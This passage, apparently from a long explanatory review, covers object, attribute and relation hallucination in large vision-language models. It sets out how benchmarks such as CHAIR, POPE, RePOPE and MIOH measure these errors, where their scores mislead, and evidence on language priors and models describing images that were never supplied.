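# Object and attribute hallucination in large vision-language models

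## What is object hallucination, and what did the 2023 survey ask researchers to solve?

Object hallucination occurs when a computer system describing a picture mentions an object that is not in it. In an early example, a captioning model named Neural Baby Talk described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although the photograph has no bench. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares that caption with one from a second model, which mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the bench scored higher (0.87 against 0.54) on CIDEr, a common automatic measure that compares a caption with ones people have written. People on the phone do sit on benches, so a reader who cannot see the photograph has no reason to doubt the caption.

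Most of these systems today are large vision-language models (LVLMs), which join a language model to an image encoder so they can answer in text about pictures. An LVLM commits an object hallucination when it mentions or confirms an object that is not in the image. An attribute hallucination gives a real object a wrong property, such as colour, number or material. *GLSim* (2025), a paper on detecting these errors, gives the example of "a red car" when the car is blue. A relation hallucination states a wrong position, action or other link between objects that are present, such as saying a cat is on a table when the cat is under it.

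The borders between these types are partly convention. In *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, wrongly describing a woman as "sleeping" is an attribute error because it involves only one object, while giving the wrong colour to a car that does not exist counts only as an object error. Researchers usually treat omissions as a separate failure, since a caption is a summary, though medical researchers often count them as hallucinations too. Most of the research is about objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) left number, attributes and position for future work, and two years later *GLSim* still concentrated on objects because the other types lacked good benchmarks.

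People who cannot check the picture are the most exposed to such errors. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an image-description app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, including some about medication dosages. Participants still rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Printed text and graphics were especially error-prone, so the 22.2% is a rate of visual error in general, not of invented objects. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), seeing several differing descriptions of the same image made users 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims.

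In medical images, a model can hallucinate a disease. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on chest X-rays, 153 of which had no confirmed abnormality. On those 153, a keyword check flagged invented findings in 54.0% of outputs from GPT-5.1 and 89.1% of outputs from Gemini 3 Flash, two commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. A falsely reported collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. The rates are probably higher than a careful clinic would see, because one of the three prompts asked for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation even about a healthy chest.

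Driving researchers worry that a model will report a pedestrian who is not there or describe a stopped vehicle as moving, two hypothetical cases from *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025). In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on questions about road scenes and found that they could score about as well with no image as with a clear one. The researchers attributed this largely to lopsided test data and weak scoring. Newer models do make some use of the image. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) found that artificial glare cut the accuracy of one, Qwen3.5-9B, from 42.1% to 29.5% on one set of questions, which would not happen if the model ignored the image. But the gap between its confidence and its accuracy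 widened by about as much as its accuracy fell, so its confidence seems to have barely changed.

### How an LVLM produces a sentence

The design of these systems helps explain how a model can answer a question about a picture it never received. The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words from which it builds text. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence and continues it with an answer.

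*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of this type. Its patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, and the connecting layer merges each block of four into one visual token, so a picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 tokens. Larger models follow the same plan. Qwen3-VL, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), has these three modules plus shortcuts that carry features from inside the encoder straight to the early layers of the language model. Its default encoder has roughly 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while its largest language model has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for any one token.

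Training goes in stages. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model. They first train the layer that connects the two, typically on captioned images, while keeping the other parts fixed. Then they train all the parts together on instructions and answers about images, and many add a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better outputs. The Qwen3-VL team trained only the connecting layer on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on around 2.1 trillion more, including text-only material to preserve its language skills. They then fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, trained it to imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning.

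The finished model writes one token at a time. Let v stand for the image, x for the user's question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, write the step that produces token number t as

yₜ ~ p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ exp[ logit(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

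The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the answer and runs the model again with the longer text.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the woman in the photograph is sitting on a chair, and after "sitting on a" the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.6 and "bench" 0.3. Greedy decoding would produce "chair" every time, while sampling would produce "bench" about three times in ten. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would be wrong every time. So some hallucinations come from random sampling and others from the model's probabilities, and comparing two methods means little unless both pick tokens the same way.

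In the formula, the image is one condition among several. Another is the question, which can itself name an object, as "Is there a bench?" does. A third is the words already written. After "while sitting on a", few continuations fit and "bench" is a good one. Once written, "bench" affects every word after it. The language prior, meaning the probabilities that text statistics alone would suggest, underlies all of these. Leng and colleagues illustrated its effect with a photograph of a black banana. As they added noise to the image, the probability of "black" fell and the model favoured "yellow" and "green".

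The basic training objective doesn't specifically reward using the image either. Shapourian and colleagues explain that developers leave visual tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the loss measures only how well the model predicts the reference text. The model can lower it by using the picture or by drawing on what people tend to write about similar pictures.

### From captioning models to LVLMs

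The problem is older than LVLMs. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested small networks that wrote one-sentence captions for MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs with labels for 80 object categories. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions named at least one object from these categories that wasn't in the photograph, a measure the researchers called CHAIR. Training a model directly for a high CIDEr score often raised this percentage. For one model, TopDown, it rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

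Large language models brought much more general knowledge, which might have been expected to reduce hallucination. In 2023, Li and colleagues ran the same count on five LVLMs and compared the results with published figures for four smaller vision-language models of the previous generation. They prompted the LVLMs with "Generate a short caption of the image".

| Model | Generation | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects as a share of all objects named | Average caption length |
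|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | older | 13.0% | 7.1% | not given |
| VinVL | older | 10.5% | 5.5% | not given |
| OFA | older | 8.9% | 4.7% | not given |
| BLIP | older | 8.8% | 4.7% | not given |
| LLaVA | LVLM | 32.7% | 10.5% | 64.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | LVLM | 25.4% | 14.8% | 35.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | LVLM | 15.0% | 11.1% | 11.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LVLM | 9.5% | 6.7% | 24.7 |
| InstructBLIP | LVLM | 3.7% | 2.6% | 8.5 |

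Three of the five LVLMs did worse than OSCAR, the weakest of the older models. MiniGPT-4 scored within the older models' range, and InstructBLIP beat them all. The comparison usually cited is the share of captions containing a mistake, which was 32.7% for LLaVA and 13.0% for OSCAR. This probably overstates the gap, because LLaVA's captions were more than seven times as long as InstructBLIP's, and a long caption has more chances to contain a mistake. As a share of objects named, the figures are 10.5% and 7.1%.

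When the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of a short caption, LLaVA's share of faulty captions rose to 62.7%. This sensitivity to wording was one reason Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about single objects. They suspected that the training data caused the hallucinations. Text-only language models had written many of the example answers used to train the worse performers, and those long, detailed answers may have mentioned things that were not in the pictures.

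### The open questions in the survey

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers these findings, though the rest of the long review is about text. It first appeared in November 2023, but the account below follows the revised version that *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* published in January 2025.

The survey divides hallucinations into factuality errors, where the text conflicts with the world, and faithfulness errors, where it departs from what the user supplied or contradicts itself. Mentioning a bench that isn't in the user's photograph would be a faithfulness error, but Huang and colleagues discuss images separately, in section 7.1, as a direction for future research.

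The survey's section first describes responses that do not match the image, including nonexistent objects, wrong attributes and incorrect relationships. It then discusses over-reliance on the language prior. Huang and colleagues cite tests in which LVLMs were easily fooled and lost a great deal of accuracy as a result. They also mention a related weakness, poor defence against inappropriate user input.

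The other two problems Huang and colleagues raised go beyond naming things that are not there. When given several images, LVLMs sometimes mix up or miss details and fail to connect the images in time or logic. A model might place the kettle from one kitchen photograph in the other. Huang and colleagues considered the cause unknown. They also noted that models can reason wrongly after recognising every visual element correctly. For example, a model might correctly count four people and three chairs, then conclude that everyone can sit down. A better vision encoder would not obviously help. In the first version of the survey, they had remarked that evaluation was mostly about object hallucination, so this type of error was getting little attention.

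Remedies at the time fell into three groups. Some researchers fine-tuned the model further to make its answers more truthful. Others corrected the model's answers afterward, typically with the help of expert vision models such as object detectors. Still others changed how the model produces an answer, using nothing beyond the model itself.

Huang and colleagues accepted that such methods worked, but objected that they usually needed extra annotated data, extra vision models or extra rounds of training, which made them hard to extend to larger systems and new fields. This objection clearly fits the first two groups better than the third. Leng and colleagues had raised much the same objection in November 2023 to explain why they were proposing a method that needed no further training.

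Huang and colleagues instead wanted more universal methods of pre-training and alignment (the later training that fits a model's answers to what people want). Given the complaint about cost, "universal" presumably means that the model should be reliable across subject areas without a separate fix for each.

Developers have since partly changed how they pre-train these models, though not necessarily for this reason. Some now introduce images while the language model is still learning from text, and a few designs drop the separate vision encoder altogether. Shapourian and colleagues say the appeal is a tighter link between images and text. However, training this way takes far more paired image and text data and can destabilise the language model early on. Their May 2026 report still lists hallucination and difficulty with multiple views among the unsolved problems of vision-language models.

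## How is it measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Researchers mostly measure object hallucination by counting the absent objects a model mentions when describing an image, as CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) does, or by asking the model whether particular objects are present, as POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) does. Both depend on MSCOCO's labels, and a model can score well on either for reasons that have little to do with recognizing objects correctly.

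### Counting absent objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues defined CHAIR as two rates, one per object instance and one per sentence:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = captions that name an absent object / all captions

Their program finds the objects by splitting a caption into words, turning plurals into singulars and looking up each word in a list of synonyms for MSCOCO's 80 categories. "Player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then checks each object against two records of what the photograph contains, the outlines that annotators drew around objects and the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It needs both because CHAIR counted too many correct words as hallucinations when it used only one. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call either one a "table",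 and people writing captions leave out much of what is in the photograph.

Neural Baby Talk's caption for the woman on the phone mentions three objects from the 80 categories: a person, a cell phone and a bench. Only the bench is absent from the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. CHAIRₛ is 1 because the single caption includes an absent object. If the caption had also mentioned a dog and a car that weren't in the image, CHAIRᵢ would have risen to 3/5, but CHAIRₛ would still be 1.

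CHAIR would not have counted an invented hat or lamp post as an error, because neither is among the 80 categories. It also doesn't penalise a caption for what it leaves out, so "A woman" would score a perfect zero. This makes models that write little, as InstructBLIP did in the 2023 comparison, look better than they are.

CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that one change of wording raised the share of faulty captions from 32.7% to 62.7% for LLaVA and from 25.4% to 76.8% for mPLUG-Owl. Longer captions explain part of the increase, since mPLUG-Owl's nearly tripled in length. But CHAIRᵢ, which divides by the number of objects named, also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA. The prompt even changed how the models ranked, with LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's under one prompt and slightly higher under the other. A CHAIR score is therefore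 hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the caption length.

### Asking yes or no

POPE avoids captions altogether. Li and colleagues picked 500 MSCOCO images, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions per image in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, of 3,000 questions each, which differ only in how the researchers chose the absent objects:

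- **Random:** any objects that the image lacks.
- **Popular:** the three most common objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, this might be a mouse.

The choice of absent objects makes a large difference. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial version. It was much more likely to say that an absent object was present if the object would have suited the scene.

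POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects that the model confirms):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions confirms all 1,500 objects that are present, so its recall is 1. Half of its answers are right, so its precision is 0.5. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667, usually written as 66.7. Tossing a coin would give about 50. A model can therefore get a score that looks mediocre but passable without receiving the picture.

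Some of the 2023 models answered "yes" to nearly every question. MultiModal-GPT did so for every question in the popular and adversarial versions and got an F1 of 66.67. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and got an F1 of 66.98, though its accuracy was 50.8%, barely above chance. Li and colleagues reported these "yes" rates and called the models overconfident, but a reader who sees only the F1 would miss the problem.

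LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" also undermines one of the POPE paper's arguments for the benchmark, that its scores depend less on wording than CHAIR's. With four wordings of each test, LLaVA's POPE scores were 68.65, 66.83, 66.67 and 67.58, with a mean of 67.43 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Its CHAIRᵢ scores ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.22. All four POPE scores are within two points of what a model would get by always answering "yes", and one equals it. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will get nearly the same score however the question is phrased. POPE may well be more stable, but showing this would have required testing a model that could tell present objects from absent ones, such as InstructBLIP.

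The check of POPE against captions is better evidence. InstructBLIP mentioned 664 objects in its captions and answered "yes" when asked about each one. MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of the 1,034 objects it mentioned. None of the objects that InstructBLIP denied appeared in its captions, and only five of those that MiniGPT-4 denied appeared in its own. InstructBLIP's captions were short, though, so they would not have named many objects anyway.

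### Errors in the labels

POPE uses MSCOCO's labels as ground truth. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 images and agree on new labels. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people in the background or behind glass. The ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

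Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. These five show how much the order changed (F1 is the mean over the three versions):

| Model | "Yes" answers, original test | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0 | 2 | 94.1 | 3 |
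| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The old labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". If a label wrongly lists broccoli in an image of parsley, a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong, while one that mistakes the parsley for broccoli is marked right. After the correction, the recall of InternVL2.5-78B (the share of objects present that it confirmed) rose from 83.1% to 93.4%. InternVL2.5-26B had a recall of 99.0%, but its precision fell from 87.1% to 84.8%.

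The fall from first place to tenth is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 1.4 points separated the top 12 models under the old labels. I would put more weight on how close the scores are than on any particular rank, because it means POPE can no longer reliably separate good models. Even with better labels, many models get over 90% of both the present and the absent objects right, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder absent objects.

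*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of how much the labels distort results for a newer model. The system speeds up models that zoom in on parts of an image. It accepts an answer from a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, straight away if that model is at least 98% confident and proposes no region to zoom in on. On POPE, 3,899 answers met this condition, and 234 of them were wrong by the original labels. By the RePOPE labels, 137 of those 234 were correct and 41 concerned ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 clear errors, about a quarter of the original count.

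The proportion would probably be lower for errors in general, since a very confident answer that conflicts with a label is more likely than most to be right. Of the 234 apparent errors, 225 were denials of an object labelled as present. Even with correct labels, these would have been omissions, not hallucinations, but they still lower a POPE score. Bad labels do not reverse every comparison, however. On the adversarial version, SpecLook led an earlier method, SpecEyes, by 1.3 points with the original labels and by 1.6 to 1.8 points with the corrected ones.

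### Attributes, counts and positions

Neither CHAIR nor POPE can detect when a model describes a blue car as red. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extends the yes-or-no format to colour, material and shape. In its hardest setting, the false attributes come from something else in the picture. For example, a model may be asked whether a road sign is green when a nearby tree is. In this setting, LLaVA answered 75.1% of object questions correctly but only 64.8% of attribute questions, and InstructBLIP showed a similar gap. The third model, mPLUG-Owl, did slightly better on attributes than on objects, but only because it answered "yes" to 92% of the object questions and so scored close to chance on them.

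Attributes fit the format less well than objects do. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, the model answered that a fence labeled as iron was metal, not iron, which counted as an error. The method also requires attributes that exclude one another, so Pham and Schott left out properties such as pattern and orientation.

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended testing to several images at once, a setting in which Huang and colleagues' survey had reported that models mix up details. The test, MIOH, has 3,484 questions on 11,732 images and covers existence, counting, attributes and position. Some questions concern the whole set of images ("Is there at least one surfboard in any of these images?"). Others ask the model to compare two images or to pick out a particular image from the set, such as the one with exactly three zebras.

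The researchers made some questions harder by choosing small or half-hidden objects, scenes that lack an object one would expect (a kitchen without a frying pan, say), or a larger number of images. They used a relabelled version of MSCOCO for existence and counting, and three annotators checked every question, so label errors should matter less here than in POPE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

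| Task | Average of 29 models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 49.4 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| Counting | 25.4 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Attribute | 32.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Position | 37.3 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| Overall | 36.1 | 63.1 | 64.4 |

Existence questions, the only kind in POPE, were the easiest for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also the easiest on average. Adding more images lowered accuracy the most. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.5% on the easy position questions to 34.1% with eight images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 37.6%.

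To find out why, Min and colleagues repeated existence questions about a set of images, this time showing the model one image at a time and combining its answers. Every model they compared did better this way than when it saw all the images together. So the models could often recognise an object in a single picture but made mistakes when they had to keep several pictures apart.

MIOH's scores measure accuracy, not hallucination rates. A model loses as much for overlooking a half-hidden dog, or for choosing Image 2 instead of Image 3, as for inventing a dog. GPT-5's score of 63.1% therefore does not mean that it hallucinated in the other 36.9% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also now have successors.

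### Scoring whole descriptions

Fixed questions cannot reveal what a model would invent unprompted. One way to score free descriptions in more detail than CHAIR does is to use a scene graph, a list of the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations, written as short triplets such as "cat, under, table". Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PLANE*, built a test of this kind called GIFT. They wrote 2,120 triplets by hand for 206 images, about ten per image. The model under test describes each image in as much detail as possible, and a parser turns the description into triplets. A judge model, which the researchers trained from Llama 3, then compares these with the handwritten triplets and a detailed human caption, and marks the hallucinated ones. This gives two scores:

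Hallu Rate = hallucinated triplets / all triplets in the description

Cover Rate = triplets judged correct / handwritten triplets for the image

Suppose an image has ten handwritten triplets and a description yields eight, two of them false. The Hallu Rate is 2/8, or 25%, and the Cover Rate is 6/10, or 60%. A cautious description with a single true triplet would have a Hallu Rate of zero but a Cover Rate of only 10%. The Cover Rate thus corrects CHAIR's bias towards short captions. However, its formula as written counts correct triplets in the description, not handwritten triplets found, so a model could raise its score by stating the same fact in several ways.

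GIFT also relies on the judge model, and models are poor at finding each other's mistakes without a reference. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had human annotators correct long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for 1,000 images, then asked models to locate the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.66 on errors that another model had inserted into corrected captions, so tests with artificial errors can make a checker look far better than it is. GIFT's judge has an easier task because it can compare against the human descriptions.

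When annotators corrected the captions, they found at least one error in 26% of those for nature photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The researchers had picked images likely to cause errors, and they counted a caption of 150 to 250 words as faulty if even one word was wrong. The nature captions had about one error per 430 words, and the poster captions had about one per 90. Misread text was the most common error in screenshots and charts, while wrong spatial relations were the most common in film frames and posters.

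### The newest models

Tests from late 2026 focus on visual questions that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 of them, from reading text to tracking objects, and reports consistent weaknesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 24 models attempted 522 tasks, and the researchers sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. They attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to inferring what the picture does not show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Perception here includes misjudging sizes and which way something faces, so most of these failures need not involve an invented object.

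The most recent frontier models do very well on easy questions when they are scored on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with images and some with text alone, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the related versions, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model at 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

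Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. CHAIR and POPE scores usually come from one answer per question, so they would not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

The exam covers easy questions in general, not just hallucination. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. In one published example, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. It could get that wrong by inventing steam, overlooking a mug or miscounting, and the 73% figure does not distinguish between these errors.

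## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

The most common explanation is the language prior, meaning that an LVLM mentions a bench because benches often appear in text about similar scenes, whether or not the picture shows one. The main alternative is poor perception, meaning that the model mistakes a small, hidden or similar-looking object for something else. Each explanation accounts for some errors. The evidence for the language prior is strongest when the image is missing or when the question refers to an absent object as if it were present, and weaker for ordinary captions.

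### Which objects do models invent?

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models' mistakes with the guesses of two simpler predictors. One was an image classifier that used the same visual features as the captioning model and listed likely objects from the picture alone. The other was a small language model that guessed each word only from the words before it. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork in the picture. The classifier's guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, so the mistake seems to come from learned word patterns rather than from misreading the image.

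To score many captions this way, the researchers used the classifier's probability for each wrong object as its image consistency. Its language consistency was 1 divided by its rank among the language model's guesses, so "fork" scored 1 here and "spoon" would have scored 1/2. They then removed parts of one captioning model, TopDown, step by step. The intact version named an absent object in 10.8% of captions, and a version without detailed spatial features did so in 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to the language model's guesses and further from the classifier's.

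This result supports both explanations. The language prior shaped the mistakes but had the most influence when the researchers degraded the visual input.

The invented objects also followed patterns in the training captions. For nearly every model, the most common invented object was a dining table, often mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". Similarly, "sink" often came after "kitchen". When the test images contained pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, TopDown's share of faulty captions rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

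Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. The four LVLMs they tested often invented objects that are common in MSCOCO, the source of most of the models' instruction data. The ten most frequent of the dataset's 80 categories accounted for 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an average image. If the models had invented all categories equally often, the figure would have been 12.5%. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

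These counts show a correlation, but they do not adjust for models naming common objects more often in general, both correctly and incorrectly. The two top-ten lists also probably overlap, since chairs and cups are common both at dining tables and elsewhere. The counts therefore cannot separate the effect of an object's overall frequency from the effect of the other objects in the scene.

### Does the model fail to see, or fail to use what it sees?

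If the language prior overrides good visual information, the model should still contain that information when it gives a wrong answer. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP, which has a companion text encoder trained to give matching pictures and phrases similar vectors. They took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, turned each object into a phrase such as "A photo of a elephant", and judged whether the object was present by how similar the phrase was to the picture. This test was right on 83% of those questions. They concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language side of the model.

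The other published figures undercut this conclusion. The encoder test had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%, which imply that about 82% of the questions the model failed concerned objects that were present. In those cases the model had overlooked an object rather than invented one. The figures also imply that the test answered "present" about 96% of the time, and a rule that always gave that answer would have been right about 82% of the time.

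The encoder test was right on only about 15% of the remaining failures, where LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly confirmed that an object was present. A stricter similarity threshold might do better. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence that the encoder registers objects the full model misses, but it gives little reason to think the encoder is right when the model hallucinates.

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities with and without the image. They measured the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

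D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

summed over the possible tokens y. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.5 without it, and "no" the rest, the divergence would be about 0.37. For LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 1.20 on correct answers and 0.46 on wrong ones, so the image had changed the wrong answers less. In one example, the picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model answered "seven" with or without it.

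The dwarf example is convincing evidence of a language prior. The averages are harder to interpret, because the image also affects the answer less when the object is too small or blurred for the encoder to represent well. Most of the wrong answers were probably omissions again.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and recorded the internal state of its language model after each of the 32 layers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that state whether the object asked about was in the image. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random present object above a random absent one, where 0.5 is guessing.

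By layer 8 the probe had an AUC of 0.958. A second probe, trained only on questions about absent objects to predict whether the model would wrongly answer "yes", reached 0.970 by layer 12. So information about whether the object was there could be read before the layer where the researchers located the mistake.

The probe can read the signal from the model's internal state, but this does not prove that the model uses it. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may pick up a pattern that the later layers do not use. To show that the signal matters, they would need to change it and see whether the answer changes. The internal state also contains the question, so the probe may have learned partly from which objects POPE asks about.

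The signal was weaker where it matters most, in separating the model's false "yes" answers from its correct ones. Bendre and colleagues' presence probe did this with an AUC of about 0.89. The model gave only 257 false "yes" answers to the 4,500 questions about absent objects, and some of those may have been correct. At the error rate Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's "no" labels, about 75 of the 4,500 labels would be wrong.

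Both experiments used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023. Bendre and colleagues caution that their layer-by-layer analysis covers one model on one benchmark. Newer models may have better encoders or use them better.

### Describing images that were never supplied

Removing the image tests newer models more directly, since anything they then describe must come from text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

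The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed non-existent medical images 200 times for each type of image, and its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

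Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage from a hallucination. A model that hallucinates adds false details within a valid "epistemic frame", such as a bench that isn't in the photograph the user supplied. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because the model proceeds as if it had received an image when it had not. Its answer can still be correct if the question contains enough clues.

When four models were tested on six visual benchmarks without the images, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Part of this comes from chance. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 25%, about a third of the accuracy with images.

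Guessing is only part of the explanation, however. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. The questions evidently contain clues to their answers, because a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat both the frontier models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

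OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes a test that removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. An earlier model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, so the result is not specific to images. The published rates also need checking, since *Is Claude Mythos the Most Dishonest*, a LessWrong post, notes that one hallucination plot in the card has a caption that seems to contradict its title.

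GPT-5's 9% is far lower than the average of over 60% in *Mirage*, which also included GPT-5, but the tests used different questions, and small changes in wording make a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer chat apps reported that the image was missing more often than the same models did through the API, until the researchers added a line saying that there was one attachment.

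These results show that a model can produce a whole description from its language prior alone, but not how much the prior contributes when there is an image. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer given with an image as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without it, and found that probes could often recognise such answers from the model's internal state. They suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and that in others the model forms a false internal representation of an image, though the second explanation is still a hypothesis. A model that gives the same answer without the image may also still have used the image when it had one.

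### Questions that presuppose an absent object

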